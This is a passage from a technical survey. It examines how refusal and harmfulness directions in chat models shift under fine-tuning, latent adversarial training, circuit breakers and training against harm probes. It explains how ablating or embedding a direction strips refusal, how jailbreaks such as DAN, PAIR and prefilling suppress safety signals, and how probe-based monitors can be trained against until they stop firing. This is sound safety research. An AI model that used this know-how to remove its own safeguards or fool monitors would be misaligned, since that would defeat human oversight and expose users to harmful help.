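| With exposure | 1.2% | 34° | 0.91 | 3%, 5%, 6% |
| With distillation | 4.9% | 6° | 1.01 | 71%, 72%, 71% |
| With both | 1.4% | 7° | 1.00 | 61%, 57%, 54% |

The damage from task training built up unevenly. Llama's final compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible task orders. Its compliance was only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% at the end of sequences that finished with them. In one order, Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last stage. Compliance also rose when the task stayed the same, with three successive portions of the Python data raising it by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

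#### The same rotation with opposite results

In Mistral, task training alone and task training with exposure turned the direction by almost the same angle, so the angle alone could not distinguish the two resulting models. Yet the first complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the second with 1.0%. The second also became worse at handling harmless requests that sound harmful, refusing 66.4% of a set of them, up from 13.0% originally.

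Behaviour can change even when the direction moves by a small angle. Mistral trained with both kinds of replay complied with 7.1% of harmful requests instead of 52.1%, although its direction had moved by only 16 degrees. Length is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Asif and Amiri recommend also tracking how far harmful prompts extend along the old refusal directions, and they treat a systematic fall as a sign of weakened safety. The length of a newly computed difference of means is a slightly different measure, but it shrank in the exposure models even though they refused more than before.

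#### A causal role lost in the first stage

Exposure made ablation much less effective in Llama. Ablating the original model's direction removed 69% of its refusals. After one stage with exposure, ablation removed only 3%, and this figure hardly changed in the next two stages. Gradual drift would not produce this pattern. The contrast with distillation held over three random seeds for one task order. In a single sequence with Gemma 2 9B, ablation removed 15% of refusals after exposure and 59% after distillation.

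One possible cause is the choice of harmless prompts for the difference of means. They came from XSTest, and exposure raised Llama's refusal rate on XSTest's harmless requests from 4.8% to 24.9%, which weakens the refusal signal. But the exposure model refused essentially all the harmful test requests, and the remaining gap of about 75 percentage points should be enough to find a refusal direction if there is still a single one at that layer.

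The wording of the supplied refusals may also have mattered, since Labunets found that varied openings make refusal harder to ablate. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Llama with both kinds of replay was trained on the same supplied refusals, and ablation still removed 54% of its refusals at the end. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that they tested one layer per model, so the refusal signal may have moved to another layer or spread over several directions.

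The negative figures for Mistral mean that ablation slightly increased refusal. By then the model refused only 15% of the harmful requests, about 9 of 60, so a couple of changed answers would shift the figures a lot. With so few refusals in the data, the difference of means probably represented mostly harmful content rather than refusal.

After task training alone, Llama's direction kept nearly all of its causal role, even though compliance with harmful requests rose more than sixfold. So a direction can still control the remaining refusals when the model refuses much less often. But these experiments ablated each version's own direction, so they don't show whether the original direction would still have worked two or three stages later.

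### Holding the direction in place

If drift causes the loss of refusal, preventing drift should prevent the loss. Du and colleagues tested this in a single ten-epoch fine-tuning run on reasoning problems and general conversation. The drift was fastest in the first epoch, and it was largest in the later layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and in the middle layers of Qwen2.

To limit the movement, they recorded how far each training answer's activations extended along the original direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)}$ before training, and penalised any change. For token $j$ of an answer at layer $l$, with $\mathbf{x}_{j,0}^{(l)}$ the activation in the original model and $\mathbf{x}_{j,t}^{(l)}$ the activation at training step $t$, the loss is

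$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{l}\sum_{j}\Big|\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)\top}\mathbf{x}_{j,t}^{(l)} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{(l)\top}\mathbf{x}_{j,0}^{(l)}\Big|$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the models learned the task as well as before, but keeping it at 1 or 2 throughout training held back learning. Du and colleagues therefore also tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs, followed by training with no penalty. The table gives the share of harmful and jailbreak prompts that the models did not refuse, with refusals identified by stock phrases.

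| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong penalty early, plus safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The penalty brought the final direction closer to the original and preserved some refusal, but on its own it never restored refusal to its original level, and the light version barely helped Llama 3. Adding 1,000 safety examples made a large difference. In Llama 2, those examples without the penalty gave 35.3%, so the penalty and the data each contributed.

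Fixing one coordinate also leaves a lot of freedom. Suppose the penalty worked perfectly, so that every harmful and harmless prompt kept its old value along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The new difference of means could still be $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{p}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is any vector perpendicular to $\mathbf{r}$. Its cosine with the old direction would be

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{p}\|^2}}$$

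If $\mathbf{p}$ is as long as $\mathbf{r}$, the direction has turned by 45 degrees, but a frozen probe along $\mathbf{r}$ gives the same scores as before. The later layers might also respond differently to that coordinate. The constraint is even looser in the actual experiment, because it applies to the tokens of mostly harmless training answers and not to the end of a harmful request, where the model starts to refuse.

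Applying the same penalty along a random direction would be a useful control, because any penalty that keeps activations near their old values could protect refusal a little just by making the model change less.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a case where refusal and the angle of the harmfulness directions recovered together. In five models trained on harmful code, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With a defence applied during training, the probability was 0.34–0.77, and the mean rotation of the harmfulness directions dropped from 54.4 to 20.4 degrees. This agreement is more interesting because the defence did not target the angles, but the defence may have improved both measures simply by limiting what the harmful data could change.

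Guo and colleagues look for the directions in LoRA weight space, not activation space, that matter most for safe answers, and largely block task training from changing the weights along them. After each fine-tuning stage they search again and merge the new directions with the old ones, so the set is neither frozen nor fully refitted, although merging can discard old directions. After three tasks, Llama 2 had a safety score of 85.2, compared with 64.8 when 10% safety data was mixed into training instead. The high score is not evidence that the directions themselves stayed valid, because the method also penalises changed answers to safety prompts and adds brief safety training whenever refusal drops too far.

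### Does more drift mean more harm?

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined 20 publicly released fine-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They computed the cosine similarity between each model's refusal direction and that of the instruction-tuned model from the same family. Among eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 1.00.

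The cosine poorly predicted how much a model had degraded. Its rank correlation with degradation was −0.23 among the 12 smaller models and no stronger than 0.3 in either direction across all 20. But degradation here is an average of scores for safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability, and a refusal direction wouldn't obviously predict how well a model answers general-knowledge questions.

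Recalculating the correlation from their published safety scores alone gives a different result. For the eight Llama models it is −0.83, so the models whose direction moved furthest generally lost the most safety. For the four Qwen3-1.7B models it is +0.8, and the model whose direction moved most, which was trained to use software tools, scored 18 points higher on safety than the original. These samples are far too small to establish either relationship, and one of the eight Llama models is the base model, which never had instruction training. The opposite signs do fit the Mistral results, where a large rotation accompanied both a loss of safety and a gain.

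The cosine also depends heavily on the layer and tokens used to measure it. Choosing another layer or averaging over more tokens shifted it by about 0.5 for several models. One version of Qwen3.5-27B built for jailbreaking had a cosine of 1.00 at layer 28 because its training had changed only layers 48 to 63.

Other measures of the size of a change have similar problems. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a multilingual fine-tuning update with random weight changes of the same size. It reports that the real update raised the rate of harmful answers, as measured by a safety classifier, by 14.1 percentage points, while the random changes caused no detectable rise. So the content of an update matters as well as its size. Overall activation drift is no more reliable. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) restored harmful behaviour with less overall drift than harmless training causes.

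Large movements don't necessarily make a property unreadable either. Cao and colleagues applied frozen probes at the end of a request, and these kept working in models with weakened refusal, even where activations had moved by up to 1.5 times the distance between the class means. The size of the drift, the readability of a property and the model's behaviour thus don't always change together, so a developer who needs to know one of them has to measure it directly.

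### Steering built into the weights

A researcher can also make a finding part of the model. Instead of ablating a direction each time the model runs, one changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it can't write along that direction $\mathbf{d}$, scaled to length one:

$$W' = W - \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top W$$

Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^\top W$ instead strengthens the direction. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied whether such edits survive later training. An earlier version appeared at an ICLR workshop as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*. They used five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, editing one copy of each to suppress refusal and another to encourage short answers. They then trained all the weights further in one of two ways. One was supervised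 fine-tuning on general instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback on conversations, with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

| Mean over five models | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
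| Length of answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal. Glass and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained refusals that directly oppose the edit but little that encouraged long answers. This explanation fits the averages better than the individual models. SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original answer length and refusal rate, and Qwen3-14B recovered most of its answer length. The researchers also never varied the share of refusals in the data. Because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used different data and settings, one cannot conclude that reinforcement learning reverses edits less.

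#### The edit stayed and the behaviour came back

The obvious guess is that supervised fine-tuning undid the edit. To check, Glass and colleagues measured how much of the weights' original strength along $\mathbf{d}$ had returned:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{tuned}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{edited}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{original}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{edited}}\|}$$

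A value of 1 would mean full recovery. In the models that had started to refuse again, the mean was 0.010, and no run in the study exceeded 0.02. Across all 20 runs, the recovery of the weights did not correlate significantly with the recovery of the behaviour. Fine-tuning did change the weights along $\mathbf{d}$ more than along random directions, but hardly any of this change pointed back towards the original weights. Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores refusal without reversing the edit.

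That may well be right, but a small change in weights can have a large effect on particular activations. Suppose $\mathbf{d}^\top W_{\text{original}}$ is a row of 4,096 numbers with length 1, and a harmful request produces an input $\mathbf{z}$ of length 1. If the two are unrelated, their product is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If fine-tuning then adds a row of length 0.02 that points exactly along $\mathbf{z}$, the added row contributes 0.02, slightly more than the original row, even though $\rho$ is only 0.02. The original row was presumably related to harmful requests, so real fine-tuning would have to restore more than this. Still, a small $\rho$ doesn't by itself rule out that refusal returned along the old direction.

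Ablating $\mathbf{d}$ again in the fine-tuned model would help decide between the two explanations, but Glass and colleagues list this as a test they did not run. If the model still refused, ordinary training would have accidentally produced a way of refusing that no longer depends on the known direction, which is what some defences aim for.

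## Refusal and harmfulness directions after adversarial robustness training

Developers use adversarial training to strengthen refusal, but the loss usually depends only on the model's answers. Training could therefore reinforce the old refusal direction, rotate it or produce another mechanism for refusal. Ablating the old and new directions in the trained model is one way to test which of these happened.

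### Latent adversarial training and its choice of layer

Latent adversarial training (LAT) splits a model at one layer. Let $f_\theta$ be the part that turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations at that layer, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns those activations into an answer. With $y_i$ as the desired answer, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

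Here the attacker only tries to make the desired answer unlikely, by adding a disturbance $\delta_i$ of length at most $\epsilon$ to the activations.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* applies latent adversarial training (LAT) to Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 4 of 32, which was chosen in preliminary runs. It reports that LAT at the wrong layer can work worse than perturbing the embeddings. The goal of those experiments was to make the model forget planted trigger phrases and undesirable text. They didn't include jailbreaks, so layer 4 may not be the best choice for strengthening refusal.

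Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific goal. Their targeted version looks for the disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer $\tilde{y}_i$ most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbed the model's activations only at the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate cap on the perturbation at each layer. Prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B chat model, 13.5% after refusal training without attacks, and 6.8% after refusal training with both embedding-space attacks and LAT. No Llama 3 model was trained with embedding-space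 attacks alone, so these figures don't isolate LAT's contribution.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a later implementation of latent adversarial training (LAT) that perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. LAT can therefore refer to rather different kinds of training. The most direct comparison of refusal directions before and after LAT uses the early version, which perturbs a single layer.

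### The refusal direction in Llama 2 before and after

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. The first was the chat model with Meta's ordinary safety tuning. The other two each added an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to that model. One adapter was trained with disturbances to the embeddings, and the other with disturbances to the activations at layer 4.

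For each version of the model, they used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute a direction, the difference between the mean activations for the two types at the last token and layer 14. They then ablated this direction at every layer and token while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. They also ablated the chat model's direction in the other versions, and separately did the same with the LAT model's direction. They ran a singular value decomposition on the 100 activation differences to find the perpendicular directions, or components, that account for most of the variance.

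| Version | Refusal after ablating its own direction | After ablating the chat model's | After ablating the LAT model's | Variance in first component | In second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% | 49% | 5% |
| With embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% | 44% | 5% |
| With LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% | 54% | 20% |

The chat model's direction kept much of its effect when applied unchanged to the other two versions, each of which had gone through one round of a different kind of adversarial training. Ablating it left about a quarter of requests refused in each version, compared with a fifth in the chat model.

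Abbas and colleagues report refusal rates only after ablation, which makes it harder to tell how much of each model's refusal depended on the direction. The original chat model probably refused nearly all harmful requests before ablation, since no direct harmful request succeeded against it in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. The additional training could have changed this rate in the other two versions. The comparison also lacked a version with the same additional training but no attacks, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the attacks.

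In the LAT model, the refitted direction worked better than the chat model's. In the embedding-trained model, the refitted direction worked worse, leaving 38.1% of requests refused, compared with 24.0% for the chat model's direction. The LAT model's direction cut refusals in the embedding-trained model to 13.7%, so a single vector with a large effect does exist there, but the refitted difference of means isn't that vector. Testing only the refitted direction would therefore wrongly suggest that embedding-space training had made refusal much less dependent on any single direction.

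Sampling noise is an unlikely reason for the poor refit. Suppose the first component is roughly the true mean difference and accounts for a share $s$ of the variance. Averaging $n$ pairs shrinks the variance of everything else by a factor of $n$, so the cosine between the estimated and true mean difference is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-s}{ns}}}$$

With $s = 0.44$ and $n = 100$, this is 0.99. Bias is a more plausible cause, since a difference of means also includes the effect of harmful content and of any other difference between the two sets of prompts.

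#### Two versions of the same results

The researchers' forum summary gives a different impression from the paper. The paper reports that LAT concentrates the encoding of refusal, and that the LAT model refuses least when each model's own refusal direction is ablated. The summary opens by describing a more distributed encoding and says that the LAT model kept the highest refusal rates.

The two statements about refusal rates are compatible because they concern different comparisons. With each model's own direction, the LAT model refused least. With the same direction applied to all three models, it refused most. To see which differences are larger than chance would produce, one can divide each by its standard error:

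$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}}$$

Values above about 2 are unlikely to arise from the choice of test prompts alone.

| Comparison of refusal rates after ablation | Difference, in points | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Own directions: chat model above LAT model | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Own directions: embedding-trained model above chat model | 17.7 | 6.4 |
| Chat model's direction: LAT model above chat model | 5.4 | 2.1 |
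| LAT model's direction: LAT model above chat model | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| LAT model's direction: LAT model above embedding-trained model | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| In the chat model: its own direction above the LAT model's | 9.6 | 4.3 |

The results therefore don't establish that LAT made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction than ordinary safety tuning did. A paired test might be more sensitive, since all the models answered the same 520 requests, but it would need the results for each request. When each model's own direction was ablated, the LAT model refused less than the embedding-trained model, mainly because ablating the embedding-trained model's direction was so ineffective.

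The best-supported claim is that the LAT model's direction suppresses refusal better than the alternatives. In all three models, it left fewer refusals than the chat model's direction. The forum summary's claim that the LAT model has the highest refusal rate is reasonably well supported in comparison with the chat model, but poorly supported in comparison with the embedding-trained model. In their discussion, Abbas and colleagues call the improvement in robustness marginal and not definitive.

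The numbers fit the paper's description of the encoding better than the forum summary's. The first two components account for 74% of the variance after LAT, up from 54% in the chat model, and the first component's share also rose. By stable rank, the measure that Labunets used, the LAT model's differences are slightly closer to one-dimensional, at about 1.9 instead of 2.0. The forum summary's description fits only in that a second component now has a substantial share of the variance, about four times as large as before. These numbers don't establish whether the second component is related to refusal. It could reflect the topics of the prompts. Ablating both components together would be a simple test.

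None of the $z$ values account for variation between training runs, because each method had only one run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines twelve models that share a data recipe but have different random seeds. No combination of layer and token passed the selection tests for a refusal direction in all twelve models, and in five of them no combination passed until the researchers dropped one test. A difference of a few points between directions read at layer 14 in three models could therefore easily come from the seed.

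#### Did refusal move to another layer?

Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with directions from other layers, and the direction from layer 14 remained the most effective in every version. This suggests that LAT did not move refusal to another layer.

At layers 2 to 4 of the LAT model, however, ablation produced many invalid answers. The researchers reported in the forum discussion that every answer was invalid at layers 2 and 3, while at layer 4 about 7% were refusals and 25% were invalid. If only refusals were counted, layer 4 would look like a better place to ablate than layer 14. But ablation that damages the model also lowers the number of refusals, so a drop in refusals is evidence about refusal only if the remaining answers make sense.

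The researchers also plotted activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful and harmless prompts separated at a later layer in the LAT model than in the others. The LAT model's early layers might still encode the distinction along a direction with less variance, where a probe could find it.

### Separate encoding of harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate harmfulness and refusal directions, where most earlier researchers had looked for a single direction. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the chat template, using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused.

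Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused, while activations at the end of the template grouped by whether the model refused. The resulting harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so measuring refusals doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction didn't change it.

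Steering along the refusal direction also gave "No" for harmful requests, which literally means that the model considered them harmless. The direction seems to promote negative words, which usually begin a refusal but don't here. A reader raised a similar objection under the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and the researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, since the direction mostly carries the signal for producing refusal words. The experiment still shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

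#### Why training might change only one of them

The refusal direction is closer to the model's output, so a training loss on the model's answers could change it without changing the harmfulness direction much. If a model already represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, training only has to strengthen the connection between that representation and refusal.

The clearest support comes from training with the opposite aim, in which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They call this adversarial fine-tuning, meaning an attack on the model's safety rather than training against attacks. It had minimal effect on the harmfulness representation. They report the same for the refusal representation on their project page, but their abstract makes the claim only for harmfulness. Cao and colleagues' results from 138 fine-tuned models are consistent with the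 harmfulness claim, since harmfulness probes kept working at the request's token positions but weakened at the template's.

Robustness training may also change the harmfulness direction, because some attacks interfere with the model's recognition of harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three successful jailbreaks. DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR, which rewords the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, suppressed both. Training against personas might therefore leave the harmfulness direction alone, while training against rewording would be more likely to change it. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

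Successful PAIR prompts also activated the refusal direction, but the model still answered them. A strong signal along that direction therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal, so measuring it after robustness training can't replace testing the model's behaviour. Behavioural tests aren't enough on their own either, because, as *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out, refusal rates can't distinguish a damaged harmfulness representation from an intact one that the model no longer uses properly.

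#### Training the two signals to occur together

Chua and colleagues also used the two directions in a defence. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the template and the refusal direction. The loss pushes both above a margin $m$:

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

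A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, where the model often detects harm it missed in the prompt. For harmless prompts, the loss pushes both cosines down to zero. After this training, attacks succeeded 4.67 times less often on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 times less often on Qwen-2.5-7B.

The researchers note that directions from the original model gradually become misaligned during this training. They therefore extract fresh ones at intervals and blend them with the old:

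$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{new}} \propto (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{fresh}}$$

This is a compromise between freezing the direction and refitting it. With a small $\beta$, one bad estimate has little effect on the direction, but the direction also adapts more slowly as the model changes.

The loss doesn't require the harmfulness and refusal directions to be parallel, but after training they were much more similar in the trained layers (25 to 28 in Llama) and in the layers after those. Earlier layers changed little. So robustness training can undo the separate encoding of harmfulness and refusal, at least in late layers and when the training targets both signals.

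#### Is the harmfulness reading worth preserving?

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the comparison of token positions on 15 chat models. To find out whether a score reflects the request or the particular model's decision about it, they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered.

Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC with which model A's score predicts A's refusals on the prompts where A and B disagree, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. They then compute

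$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both models assign the same score to each prompt, the score predicts B's refusals as badly as it predicts A's well, and the result is 0. The result is positive if each model's score predicts that model's own refusals. The median was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the template, so the separation by position is well preserved.

The harmfulness reading was much less useful than the original work suggested. The monitors were almost perfect on ordinary prompts, but on reworded ones Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness monitor had a median AUC of 0.65, even when trained on 2,000 examples per class. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.75 with the same examples. A linear probe at the end of the request reached 0.81, but a classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings reached 0.79 without access to the model.

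Harmfulness probes applied at the request may therefore be stable simply because they mostly detect its wording, which the model still has to represent after fine-tuning. A probe that survives adversarial training for this reason could still miss the reworded requests that the training was meant to handle.

With its threshold set to raise as many false alarms as the model's own refusals did, the monitor applied to the template caught 44% of the harmful reworded prompts. Refusals caught 32%, and the same kind of monitor applied to the request caught 23%. Much of the gain over refusals may come from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched for stock phrases, and in a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

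### Refusal along several directions

The tests on Llama 2 ablate one direction at a time. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven directions, each for a different reason to refuse or not comply. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes, while others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

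Steering along almost any of these directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The style of refusal differed, for example a safety warning or a statement that the model has no body. Ablation gave quite different results. The figures below are the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused.

| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
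|---|---|---|---|
| Single category, lowest of eleven | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Single category, highest of eleven | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from all categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Steering can work along every direction even when ablation mostly fails. Suppose, for example, that each refusal direction is $\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}_i$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is a shared part that causes refusal and $\mathbf{s}_i$ is specific to one category. If $\mathbf{c}$ and all the $\mathbf{s}_i$ are perpendicular to one another and equally long, any two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5, as in the real model. Adding any $\mathbf{r}_i$ also adds $\mathbf{c}$, so steering along each one causes refusal.

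Ablating a direction removes a fraction of the component along $\mathbf{c}$ equal to the squared cosine between $\mathbf{c}$ and that direction. For a single $\mathbf{r}_i$ this fraction is $\frac{1}{2}$, so half of the shared signal remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all eleven directions mostly cancels their specific parts, which raises the squared cosine to $\frac{11}{12}$ and leaves only a twelfth of the signal after ablation.

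Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues found some support for a part of refusal that is shared across categories. A small set of latents was associated with refusal in every category, alongside many others specific to one or a few. But their account of ablation is not entirely consistent. According to the text, ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals and leaves about 30 to 50% of other refusals, but in the table, ablating the same kind of direction removes only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. The contrast between single and mixed directions is large in all three models, but the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

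#### What a test of one direction misses

When ablation has less effect after adversarial training, the model may have spread refusal over more directions. Alternatively, the new difference of means may contain less of the shared part, perhaps because the training changed which harmful prompts the model recognises. Ablating a direction computed from a mixed set of prompts, or ablating several directions together, would help distinguish the two. In Abbas and colleagues' embedding-trained model, another model's vector worked, which suggests that a poor estimate was at least part of the problem.

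Two perpendicular directions don't necessarily work independently. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several refusal directions that do act independently, but also showed that perpendicular directions don't always do so. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that ablating a safety direction in Qwen3-8B removed political censorship, even though the safety and political censorship directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.05). Finding a new refusal direction perpendicular to the old one is therefore poor evidence that adversarial training has built a second mechanism. Testing for one would require ablating each direction and checking whether the other still works.

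Changes in the wording of refusals can also make measurements of refusal inaccurate. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits refusal in Gemma 2 9B into one component for dangerous content and another for questions about the model itself. At layer 20, ablating either component mainly affected responses to the matching kind of request. At layer 31, ablating the content component changed many refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings that the request was dangerous. A search for stock phrases could count those warnings as compliance, and adversarial training that teaches a new style of refusal could cause the same mistake.

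*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that subcategories of harmfulness don't converge on a single direction during the training of OLMo 3 7B, though their directions remain related. Adversarial training that concentrates on one kind of harm, such as weapons, could thus shift the direction for that kind and leave the others nearly unchanged. An average over all harmful prompts might barely show this shift.

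### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaking changes activations more than LAT does, because its loss acts on them directly. It trains a model to make its activations on harmful text roughly perpendicular to the original model's activations on the same text, while keeping activations on ordinary text close to the original.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) applies its loss at layers 10 and 20. The researchers compared activations before and after training and found no substantial change at layer 5, as expected, since it comes before the targeted layers. Activations at later layers changed, and their norms often increased dramatically, although the training did not control them.

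A hypothetical example shows how this could affect an old direction. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. Along the old difference of means $\mathbf{r}$, they score $0.1$ and $-0.1$. Training then moves the harmful average to a vector perpendicular to both and leaves the harmless average in place. The harmful average now scores 0 along $\mathbf{r}$, which is on the old boundary, so a frozen probe would miss about half of the harmful cases. The new difference of means has a cosine of only 0.16 with the old one, or 0.07 if the harmful activations also become three times as long. But along a refitted probe's direction, the two groups would be further apart than before.

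So circuit breaking could move activations very far without erasing anything. The published cosines and norms describe whole activations, so we can't use them to confirm what happens along a refusal or harmfulness direction. The real training examples also vary around their averages, and the harmful ones may not all move the same way.

The researchers also trained harmfulness probes on the same data, as an alternative to changing the model's activations. Small nonlinear probes performed nearly as well as circuit breaking, so much of the information needed to recognise harmful text was apparently readable before robustness training.

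## Training against probes that are frozen or refitted

The circuit-breaker researchers used their probes only as monitors. A developer could instead train the model until a probe stops detecting harm, but this directly rewards changes that invalidate the finding behind the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 paper by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compares freezing the probe during such training with refitting it after every weight update.

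### The training loop

The researchers began with two chat models that answer harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had refusal training. The other was an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, meaning that directional ablation was built into its weights so that it no longer refuses.

They fitted a probe at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public dataset, giving each token the label of its whole answer. Each training step then had four parts:

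1. The current model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts.
2. The probe scores every token of those answers.
3. One update to the model's LoRA matrices lowers the scores.
4. The probe either stays as it was or is fitted again on the changed model.

If $z(\mathbf{h}_t)$ is the score for the activation at token $t$, with positive scores meaning harmful, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens, the loss is

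$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z(\mathbf{h}_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

The first term is a hinge loss that reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower, so tokens well inside the harmless side no longer affect training. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary conversations. The loss does not reward refusing or any other particular way of answering.

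The researchers compared frozen probes with two kinds of refitting in step 4. An updated probe continues from its current weights after each model update, and a linear one gets 2,000 more fitting steps each time. A retrained probe is fitted from scratch after each update. Both kinds of refitting use the same 1,500 labelled answers, run through the changed model. Training lasted up to 50 steps, so a run with refitting amounts to as many as 50 very short rounds of training the model and refitting the probe, all with the same objective.

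The researchers also trained against groups of 16 nonlinear probes, and they call each group a polytope. A token counts as harmless only if all 16 probes give it a negative score.

### Zero loss, harmful answers

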